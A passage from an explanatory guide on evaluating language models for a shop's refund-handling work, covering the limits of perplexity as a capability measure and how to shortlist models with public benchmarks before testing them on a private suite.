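Perplexity would not measure most of what the refund suite tests. Kaplan (2026), replying on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's figures too. He pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and to be helpful and harmless assistants.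 That later stage probably has a large effect on whether a model asks for a photograph when the template requires one.

Models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's own figures show similar perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

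Mowshowitz also notes that differences in training data and in how models split text into tokens make the values hard to compare between companies. If two models predict a passage equally well but the second splits it into 30% more tokens, the same total uncertainty is spread over more tokens, so the second model would have a perplexity of about 5 when the first has 8. Measuring per character instead of per token would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for the differences in training data.

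### Shortlisting with benchmarks and deciding with the suite

Because benchmarks are good at separating models that are far apart, the shop can use them to decide which models to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends four questions about any public score. They apply to refunds almost as well as to programming:

1. Are the tasks older than the end of the model's training data, so that it may have seen them?
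2. How good are the tests at rejecting wrong answers?
3. Who ran the benchmark, with what software, and how similar were the tasks to the team's own?
4. How does the model score, under the same procedure, on the team's own past work?

The shop can answer the first three questions from published reports, though not every report will include the details. A benchmark of customer service agents with a standard setup deserves more weight than a mathematics score. The shop can also rule out models that cost too much, respond too slowly or will be retired too soon. It needs the private suite to answer the fourth question.

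The shortlist can be fairly long. Even with GPT-6 Astra, all 200 replies would cost only about $6 before grading, so most of the expense is staff time spent reading the flips. It makes sense to include a cheap model or two with middling public scores, since one of them may turn out to be another Llama 3.1 70B. But the more models the shop tries, the more likely the winner is to have done well partly by luck, so the shop should also test it on new cases before deciding.

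A model may do well on public tests of customer service but fail half of the shop's refund cases. The developers should then suspect their own test first, because a low output limit or a rejected setting could cause that many failures. Reading ten of the replies would probably reveal such a problem. If the replies are complete but wrong, such as promises of refunds on orders from last spring, the shop should reject the model for this job, however high its public scores are.
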